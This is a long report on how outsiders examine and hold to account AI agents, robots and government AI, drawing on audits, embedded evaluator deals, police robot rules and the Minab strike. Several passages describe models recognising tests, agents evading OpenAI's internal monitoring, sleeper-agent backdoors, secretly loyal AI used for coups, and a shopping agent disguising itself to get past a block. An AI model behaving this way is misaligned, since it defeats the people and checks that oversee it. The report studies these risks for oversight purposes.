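| Logs and settings | What the agent did for real users, and what it had permission to do | Behaviour in situations that have not arisen |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model holds knowledge or abilities that it does not show | Why the developer built it this way, and who monitors it |
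| Documents and staff | What the developer knew and how it responded | Anything that nobody wrote down or will discuss |

An examiner who can only ask a system questions has what engineers call black-box access. They can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but no finite number of questions can prove that there are none. They also cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if an operator can switch the filter off. If the developer knows the questions in advance, it can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. The system's own explanations are no more dependable here than in an accident investigation.

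*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access yields evidence about the actual system, whereas a developer's documents describe what the system is supposed to do. Examiners can easily repeat the questions, do not need to know how the system works, and are less likely to cause a leak than if they had deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs deeper access, so it conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than it seems to.

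Logs and settings matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what its operator has connected it to. A model may answer every test question about spending correctly and still empty an account if the operator has given it a card with no limit. An examiner who can see the agent's permissions will notice the missing limit, and one who can read a sample of its logs can find out whether the agent has already emptied an account.

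The next level of access gives the examiner the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, and lets them watch its internal activity as it runs. Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a chatbot that may flatter its users by adapting its answers to their politics. An examiner who can only ask questions might compare a thousand answers and find no difference, but the next answer could still show one. Access to the model's internals lets the examiner check whether it represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot isn't flattering users in this way, because it has nothing to adapt to.

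An examiner with access to the weights can also retrain a copy of the model. Developers train models not to use harmful abilities, but a small amount of further training can bring those abilities back. Retraining therefore helps to show whether a model has lost an ability or merely stopped displaying it. This is especially important for models that anyone can download and modify.

Casper and colleagues want examiners to see training data, internal test results and the reasoning behind design decisions, because even complete access to a model does not show what its developer knew. They also consider help from the developer's engineers useful. Audits of widely used training datasets have found child abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test results can show whether a company found a problem and released the product anyway, which matters directly in deciding who should answer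 for the harm.

Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model, which criminals could then misuse. Casper and colleagues answer that examiners can run tests on the developer's servers without copying anything, or work in a secure room on its premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts could include penalties for leaks, and the developer's own employees may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access both thorough and secure, because an examiner could use some apparently harmless data to reconstruct the model. They also ask examiners to state what access they had, since a report of no problems means little without that information.

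### Examining a machine without its maker's permission

Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart, so outsiders can examine it without the manufacturer's invitation. In September 2025 Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security products, published *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. It covers the hardware, software and network traffic of the G1, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. In a companion paper, *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), he and the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the robot sent data about its sensors and internal state to two outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They argued that this broke European data protection law. They also found that an attacker could take control of the robot, although they considered its overall security design the most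 mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

Makris and Finisterre said they contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. At the end of September, after the findings became public, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon distribute the updates.

The researchers' measurements show that data left the robot but not what anyone did with it. Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in alarming people about robot security. But anybody with a G1 and the right skills could repeat the measurements, so readers did not have to trust the company. The robot's owner would not have learned about the transmissions from a label on the robot or from China's identity code for humanoids.

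Outsiders find it harder to examine a hosted AI agent without the developer's permission, because the developer keeps the software on its own computers and can close their accounts. Terms of service often forbid users from trying to get round a product's safeguards, which safety testers have to do. After the film artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney reproduced scenes from films, the company banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account.

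*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour, in which AI companies promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith and follow published rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a flaw before publicising it. It also proposes a technical safe harbour, which would prevent companies from suspending these people's accounts. A university or another independent body could vet applicants to stop abusers from posing as researchers. Alternatively, a company could let people appeal after a suspension.

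A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but it is less clear whether that protects someone testing an agent for racial bias. A malicious user could also claim to be a researcher. The proposal handles this reasonably well by making protection depend on how a person behaved. Someone who used a flaw to steal customers' data would have broken the rules, whatever they said about their motives.

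Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues note that software security has established reporting channels, whereas people who discover a flaw in an AI system may email one company or post it on social media. Yet the same flaw often affects several companies' models and every product built on them. The paper proposes a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

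A shared channel for reporting flaws would be particularly useful for agents, because a business that builds an agent on HubSpot's platform may never hear about a flaw that somebody reported to OpenAI, which supplies the model. The channel would also need a deadline after which flaws can be published, since publishing too early helps attackers and waiting indefinitely leaves users at risk. The auditors of pymetrics' hiring software allowed 30 days. A coordination centre could have pressed Unitree during the months when it didn't respond, but it would still have needed the threat of publication, or a regulator, to get an answer.

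### Examiners inside the company

Uninvited researchers cannot see models that a company has not released. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests shortly before release come too late. The OpenAI system that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the finished product could not have caught the problem. Apollo Research adds that many dangers depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors all the agents its staff use.

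The first attempts at deeper access were short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise.

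Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It gives its other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish.

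A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All but Goodfire will mainly assess whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether the company would notice. Goodfire studies models' internal activity, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work.

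The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the examiner** | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| **What the examiner sees** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
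| **Who may redact** | Anthropic, within set categories such as customer data | OpenAI, for confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for trade secrets and other non-public information |
| **Who may publish** | METR, without a veto | Apollo Research, with limits on using what staff say | Transluce, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

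Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot does not give Transluce employee-like access. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including the results for unreleased models. The committee can therefore act on findings that the public will not see, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether it should have acted.

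Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule is unlikely to reassure an employee who wants to report wrongdoing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right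 to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Anthropic's terms look much better on paper, but METR's first large assessment shows how much redaction can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The team neither requested nor received access to the company's unreleased models.

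According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR wrote that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

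McCandlish's argument has some force, since publishing a method for building powerful AI faster could be dangerous. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, so objections to its independence matter more as more material is redacted.

### Whether an invited examiner is independent

The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails this test because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit of people they had lived with or dated.

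METR's record is better than this suggests. It publicly criticised Anthropic's survey, and it challenged the company's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. It took no payment for the eleven-week assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Under earlier terms Anthropic could veto a review outright, yet Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But in both of its reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR agreed with the company that the danger was low. Nobody yet knows what either side would do if a finding threatened to stop the release of a valuable product.

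An examiner can have a financial conflict of interest even if no one pays for the examination. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had refused. An examiner that hoped for such an offer would have a reason to please the potential buyer. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate, which is sensible but leaves each company to enforce the rule on its own examiners.

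Financial auditors have long had a worse conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Casper and colleagues note that American law addresses this with common standards, conflict-of-interest rules, and a board that oversees auditors. AI examiners have made a modest start on similar safeguards. Transluce will report the conditions of its work according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can see how independent it was.

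Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that examiners' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, the first team's ties matter less. This is why the Unitree study is easier to trust than its sponsor's business would suggest, and why redacted evidence is a serious loss.

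Legislation can at least prevent a developer from dismissing its examiners. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). This answers Gyges' point about revocable authority. It does less about closeness between developer and examiner, since a developer may still prefer a friendly auditor. The law is also aimed at a handful of very large companies, so it will not give a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot an independent examination of that robot.

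### Machines that recognise a test

Even a fully independent examiner has to find out how the machine behaves when nobody is examining it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* assumed in 2024 that an AI system's answers in an audit would faithfully reflect its behaviour in practice. That assumption no longer holds. Work by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects what they do. A good result may therefore mean only that a model behaves well when it thinks somebody is checking.

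Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University found higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road. Engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could eventually find it and identify the people responsible. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so examiners would have no such code to look for.

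Examiners had hoped to learn what models are doing by reading the reasoning that many of them write out as they work. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. Anthropic's researchers already monitor models with tools that look directly at their internal activity, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

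These limits weaken clean results much more than findings of misbehaviour. If a machine misbehaves in a test, the failure is real whether or not the machine knew it was being watched. A developer that advertises a clean result should have to say how its examiners allowed for the possibility that the model recognised the test. Examiners can also study ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. For an agent, this means reading samples of its logs. They may still miss rare behaviour, and the users whose tasks appear in those logs have an interest in privacy.

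Some of the most useful findings do not depend on the model's honesty. In the summer of 2026, two researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that an agent could have avoided the monitoring, and that when the work began OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Because this gap was in the company's procedures, a model could not have hidden it by behaving well, and no outsider could have discovered it by questioning the model.

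## The case for public scrutiny of machines used by the state

An independent examiner can test whether a police robot recognises faces accurately, but cannot determine whether a city should let its police have one. Supporters of public scrutiny think residents should make that decision because they cannot avoid the machine. A shopper who distrusts one company's agent can use another, but someone the police film or search cannot choose a different police force. The state may also hire the examiners and classify their findings.

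*Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023), a paper on Boston University's website, bases the case for public scrutiny on the principle of American government that an executive agency needs authority from a legislature for what it does. Elected representatives should therefore decide whether the police may use a technology that could restrict people's rights. They cannot decide sensibly unless they and the voters know what the machine does, where it goes and whether it works.

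### What police robots do and who approves them

Police robots range from bomb-disposal machines that an officer steers to patrol robots that follow a route without supervision. Some have thermal cameras, and some can recognise faces or read number plates. A robot that reads plates on every patrol can build a record of who visits a clinic, a mosque or a political meeting. Few are armed, but in 2016 the Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot.

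Isaacs and colleagues found almost no American law on police ground robots in 2023. Twenty states had laws on police drones, but only seven of those states addressed weapons and only two addressed facial recognition.

Reliable evidence that the robots work was also scarce. Knightscope, which makes a patrol robot called the K5, claimed that crime reports in Huntington Park, California, fell by 46% after the police there began using it. The police chief admitted that, although the robot had been useful for investigating vandalism against it, he had few examples of arrests it had helped to make.

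The police in Chula Vista, also in California, held public meetings before they started sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. They publish maps of the flights and figures on response times. Drones reached life-threatening incidents in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 minutes for officers on the ground. This openness also helped the police make their case. Although the police compile the figures themselves, residents can still compare the benefit with the number of flights over their homes.

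The Policing Project at New York University's law school has drafted rules that would require this openness. Friedman founded the project, so its rules and the Boston University paper are not independent proposals.

| When | What the rules would require |
|---|---|
| Before a robot is used | Regulations that list its permitted uses; advance notice of where it will patrol and why |
| While it is in use | A human decision about where it goes, with commands logged automatically; a named officer behind any conversation |
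| After each use | A record of the incident, the robot's purpose, the data and analysis involved, and the outcome |
| From time to time | Audits by an official such as a state attorney general |

People could sue over violations, or an independent body could order a remedy. Manufacturers would also need a way to disable a robot that a police force was using illegally. That would give private companies some control over police equipment, so someone else would have to decide when the police had broken the law.

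Advance notice of patrols is meant to reveal whether the police send robots to some neighbourhoods and human officers to others, or station robots outside protests and places of worship. Burglars could also use it to learn which streets to avoid. This risk matters less for a patrol robot, which is supposed to deter crime by being seen, than for a drone following a suspect. The Policing Project would allow secrecy where a police force documents significant reasons for it. A force could abuse this exception unless an outsider checked the reasons.

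Approval in advance is especially important because American courts offer limited help afterwards. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, people can usually win damages from a police officer only if an earlier case with very similar facts established that the conduct was illegal. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after an officer released a police dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. He lost, even though an earlier ruling had forbidden releasing a dog on someone who was lying down. Almost nothing a new kind of robot does will have a precedent that close. Isaacs and colleagues therefore want councils to approve narrowly defined robots, so that the police have to ask again for any new capability.

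### San Francisco and New York

AB 481, a 2021 California law, requires police forces to list their military equipment and its uses. The elected body that oversees each force must approve the list at a public meeting. San Francisco's police owned several remote-controlled robots, so they had to state in writing how they might use them, as Symon (2022) explained in the California Globe. A city supervisor proposed a sentence forbidding robots to use force against anyone. The police replaced it with a clause that allowed deadly force in extreme cases.

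On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to approve a policy allowing police to use robots for lethal force. Police Chief William Scott called a lethal robot "a last resort option" for incidents of mass violence, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The decision drew protests and widespread criticism. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reported that Supervisor Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent it would set for other cities. On 6 December, the supervisors voted unanimously to ban lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots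 from using deadly force for now* (2022).

Disclosure changed the outcome only in combination with campaigning, news coverage and a second vote. The clause was already public when the supervisors first approved it, and campaigners from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, had spent months opposing it, as they recount in ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*. Most residents probably heard of the clause only through news of the first vote. The city's ordinances need two votes, so opponents had a week to put pressure on supervisors before the second. Anyone who agreed with Scott will think the city made a mistake, but AB 481 ensured that it argued about the policy before an emergency, whereas Dallas decided during one.

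New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The public has 45 days to comment, but the act does not give the City Council power to reject the policy. In 2022 the city's Department of Investigation criticised the police for covering different technologies with a single policy and for using generic language, which made it hard to tell what a particular device could do.

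New York police leased a robot dog, Digidog, and sent it to a Bronx neighbourhood and a Manhattan housing project. They gave it up in 2021 after a public outcry. In April 2023 they announced that Digidog was back and that a K5 robot would patrol Times Square and its subway station. Isaacs and colleagues note that the council had neither authorised nor funded the new robots, because the police paid for them with the proceeds of seized property. Public anger had forced the police to give up the robot dog, but they could bring it back without a vote once the anger faded.

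### Public registers of government AI

People can see a robot on the street, but they can't see the software that ranks benefit claims for investigation or assesses asylum applications. Public registers of government AI are meant to make such systems visible. Journalists and campaigners can then ask about a system before it harms anyone, and anyone who receives an unfavourable decision can find out whether software might have influenced it.

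The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, including many used in welfare, education, policing and migration. Providers must register a system before putting it on the market, and public authorities must register that they use it. Anyone will be able to search most of the database. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

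Authorities that use high-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, the most coercive uses, will register it in a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. These entries will also contain fewer details. A Dutch resident will thus be unable to look up software that helps decide whom the police investigate, although the public section will cover software used to help award benefits. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

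Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a smuggler who knew which features of a journey set off an alert could plan around them. But a smuggler gains little from learning that the border police use risk-scoring software, who supplied it and whether anyone has tested it for bias. The Act could have made those facts public and kept the technical details confidential.

A public register can also omit most of what it is supposed to contain. The Netherlands has had a national register of government algorithms since 2022. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 public bodies, which reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these systems were in the register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half. Registration was still largely voluntary, so the EU's compulsory database may be more complete. But nobody could have told from the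 Dutch register how much was missing. The total emerged only because an official auditor asked each body for a list, and it still depended on the bodies knowing what they used and reporting it honestly.

### AI that is secretly loyal to a few people

Registers and votes are designed on the assumption that a machine serves the institution that bought it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider in *AI-Enabled Coups* what could happen if it served somebody else. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and enough of them may refuse to stop the attempt. If AI systems take over this work, a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate.

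"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could openly order AI systems that obey him or her rather than the law. A few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup. Or somebody could train a system to appear obedient to the state while secretly advancing that person's interests. The head of an AI company could do this, as could a few employees or a foreign spy. A hidden loyalty could also spread, because developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, and a disloyal system could train them to share its loyalty. Such a system would not have to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

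No government system is publicly known to have a secret loyalty of this kind, but researchers have already trained simpler forms of hidden behaviour into models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on government use of AI, distinguishes such "backdoors", which need a trigger, from more sophisticated loyalties that would persist across many situations without one.

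Davidson and colleagues want several independent parties to inspect the AI that governments and armed forces use, because any single inspector might be working for coup plotters. The company that built the system could have given it a secret loyalty. A ministry's inspectors answer to a minister, who might be the person the system secretly serves. If inspectors answered separately to the legislature, the courts, the armed forces and an outside body, a plotter would have to deceive or corrupt all of them.

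Several inspectors are also more likely than one to find something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. The result is encouraging for inspectors with deep access, but the teams knew it was an exercise, and no determined enemy had hidden the aim. *AI Integrity* accepts that inspectors may never be certain that a system is clean, so it also recommends monitoring that blocks harmful actions while the system is in use.

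Ordinary citizens cannot search a model for a hidden loyalty, but they can demand to know which systems can use force or give orders to those who do, and whether people outside the government's control have inspected those systems. A government could publish this information without revealing how the weapons work.

### Secrecy and the strike on a school in Minab

Armed forces have better reasons for secrecy than a city's police. An enemy who knew how software selected targets could hide from it or feed it decoys, and publishing the intelligence behind a strike could expose informants. A public vote on each system or target would be unworkable in the middle of a war. It is harder to decide how much a government should publish after a strike has killed the wrong people.

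On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts reach 175. Within two weeks, a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026).

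The American forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and lets officers plan strikes in one program. It helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven included Anthropic's model Claude, which helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).

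Reports agree that the information about the school was out of date. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation recounted by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that a building listed as an Iranian naval facility had changed, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because the military's computer systems were not connected. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the building as a school.

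Accounts differ on how much Maven contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review cited reliance on Palantir's software, old intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, because a hurried officer may approve a recommendation based on an old record without checking the recommendation or the record.

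Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If he did not know, Anthropic could hardly explain how the military had used its model.

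The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. Without them, the public cannot know what Maven displayed about the building, how long anyone spent checking it, who approved the strike, or whether the software had made similar mistakes elsewhere. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been almost complete for months. Advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had reportedly told staff that the findings would not be released until after the elections of 3 November. The need to protect military methods would not explain that timing, because it would continue after the elections.

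An armed force can learn from a mistake without publishing it. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes may prevent another strike like the one at Minab, but if officers trusted the software too much, adding more could make the problem worse. Outsiders cannot tell which is more likely while the findings are secret. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decided.

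The government has also been selective about what it keeps secret. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir and the government have demonstrated Maven in videos and now share more about it than ever. An enemy would probably learn less from a statement that a 2019 warning never reached the targeting staff than from those demonstrations. The Pentagon could publish the sequence of errors, Maven's part in it and the number of people who reviewed the target, while removing the names of informants and the capabilities of its sensors. Members of Congress with security clearance could read the full version and say whether the public one was fair.

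## The case that compulsory openness does harm

Many people who have done nothing wrong have strong reasons for secrecy. Someone whose agent orders medicine may not want anyone to link the order to them. A small company may fear that a large rival will block its product as soon as the product identifies itself. Opponents of compulsory openness argue that it would hurt these people most, because they would obey the rules while fraudsters ignored them.

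### Following people through their agents

A personal agent can learn more about its user than a bank or a search engine does. It may know about an illness, the trip to see a specialist and the friend who is coming along. Critics of identifiers for AI systems ask who would issue them. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its stored information and its task, so an institution that certified each agent as safe would need to see all three. The institution would then hold the most private facts about everyone who used an agent. Companies and governments already have many of these facts in separate places, but this institution could search them all at once.

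In a country with independent courts, the law could limit what the institution collected. But most people do not live in liberal democracies, and an authoritarian government could adopt the same technical standard without those limits.

Chan and colleagues did not propose collecting this much, and would attach a user's name only where the stakes were high. But even if a register contains no conversations, whoever runs it can find the name behind an identifier that a clinic, a newspaper or a trade union has recorded.

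Defenders of anonymous speech also worry that compulsory openness would identify people who speak through agents. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the law and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". Someone who uses an agent to publish complaints about an employer has the same reason to stay anonymous as McIntyre did. Even before anybody looks up a name, people who expect the authorities to trace them may decide not to speak.

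However, the anonymity that protects whistleblowers also protected the operator of crabby-rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. No rule can distinguish in advance between whistleblowers and operators like this one.

One reply is to require full identifiers only for agents that businesses and governments run, since these have the most power over individuals. A personal agent would carry a user code and perhaps the name of its model, and a court could order the release of the user's name after a crime. But the two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart. A fraudster would call his agent personal, and crabby-rathbun really was one person's experiment.

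The other reply is to use pseudonymous identifiers, with a different code for each site that the operator would trace to a person only under a court order. This still requires trust in several people:

- The operator must protect the secret from which it calculates the codes. A thief who took the secret and the list of accounts could recognise every user at every site.
- The operator must also refuse informal requests. Serve Robotics emailed video from a delivery robot to the Los Angeles police without a subpoena, and a company could hand over a name just as easily.
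- The judges must be willing to turn the police down.

A leak can do a lot of damage. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services, and the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year.

A legislature could reduce these risks by having two bodies each hold only part of the information needed to trace someone, making operators delete old records, and requiring the police to notify people after tracing them. None of this would help in a country where the government controls both bodies and the courts. There, the safer choice is to use no identifiers that can be traced to individuals, and to accept that some abuse by agents will go unpunished.

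### Why Perplexity would not identify its shopping assistant

A website that can recognise an agent can also block it. The best-known dispute over such blocking is between Amazon and Perplexity, an American AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can shop for the user.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer complained to Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity had placed orders for customers in November 2024 through Amazon accounts it managed itself. According to the letter, Perplexity then agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached a deal. In August 2025, Amazon discovered Perplexity's Comet assistant logging in to customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block.

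Browsers send websites a short text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant.

Kaba argued that Amazon needs to know about agents so that it can monitor them and restrict those that put customers' data at risk or make their shopping worse. For example, Comet did not offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

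Perplexity compared its assistant to an employee. In a blog post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, the company wrote that a user's agent "has exactly the same permissions you have". It also argued that Amazon was really worried about shoppers seeing fewer ads, which Amazon disputed, according to FindLaw.

Both comparisons are incomplete. A restaurant that refuses a delivery app loses some orders, but it does not usually run a competing app. An employee who shops for somebody does not have to say so, but the shop can still ask the employee to leave for being disruptive.

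### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's assistant out of customers' accounts until the case ended. She reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. She also declined to make Amazon post the $1 billion bond Perplexity had requested, PPC Land reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

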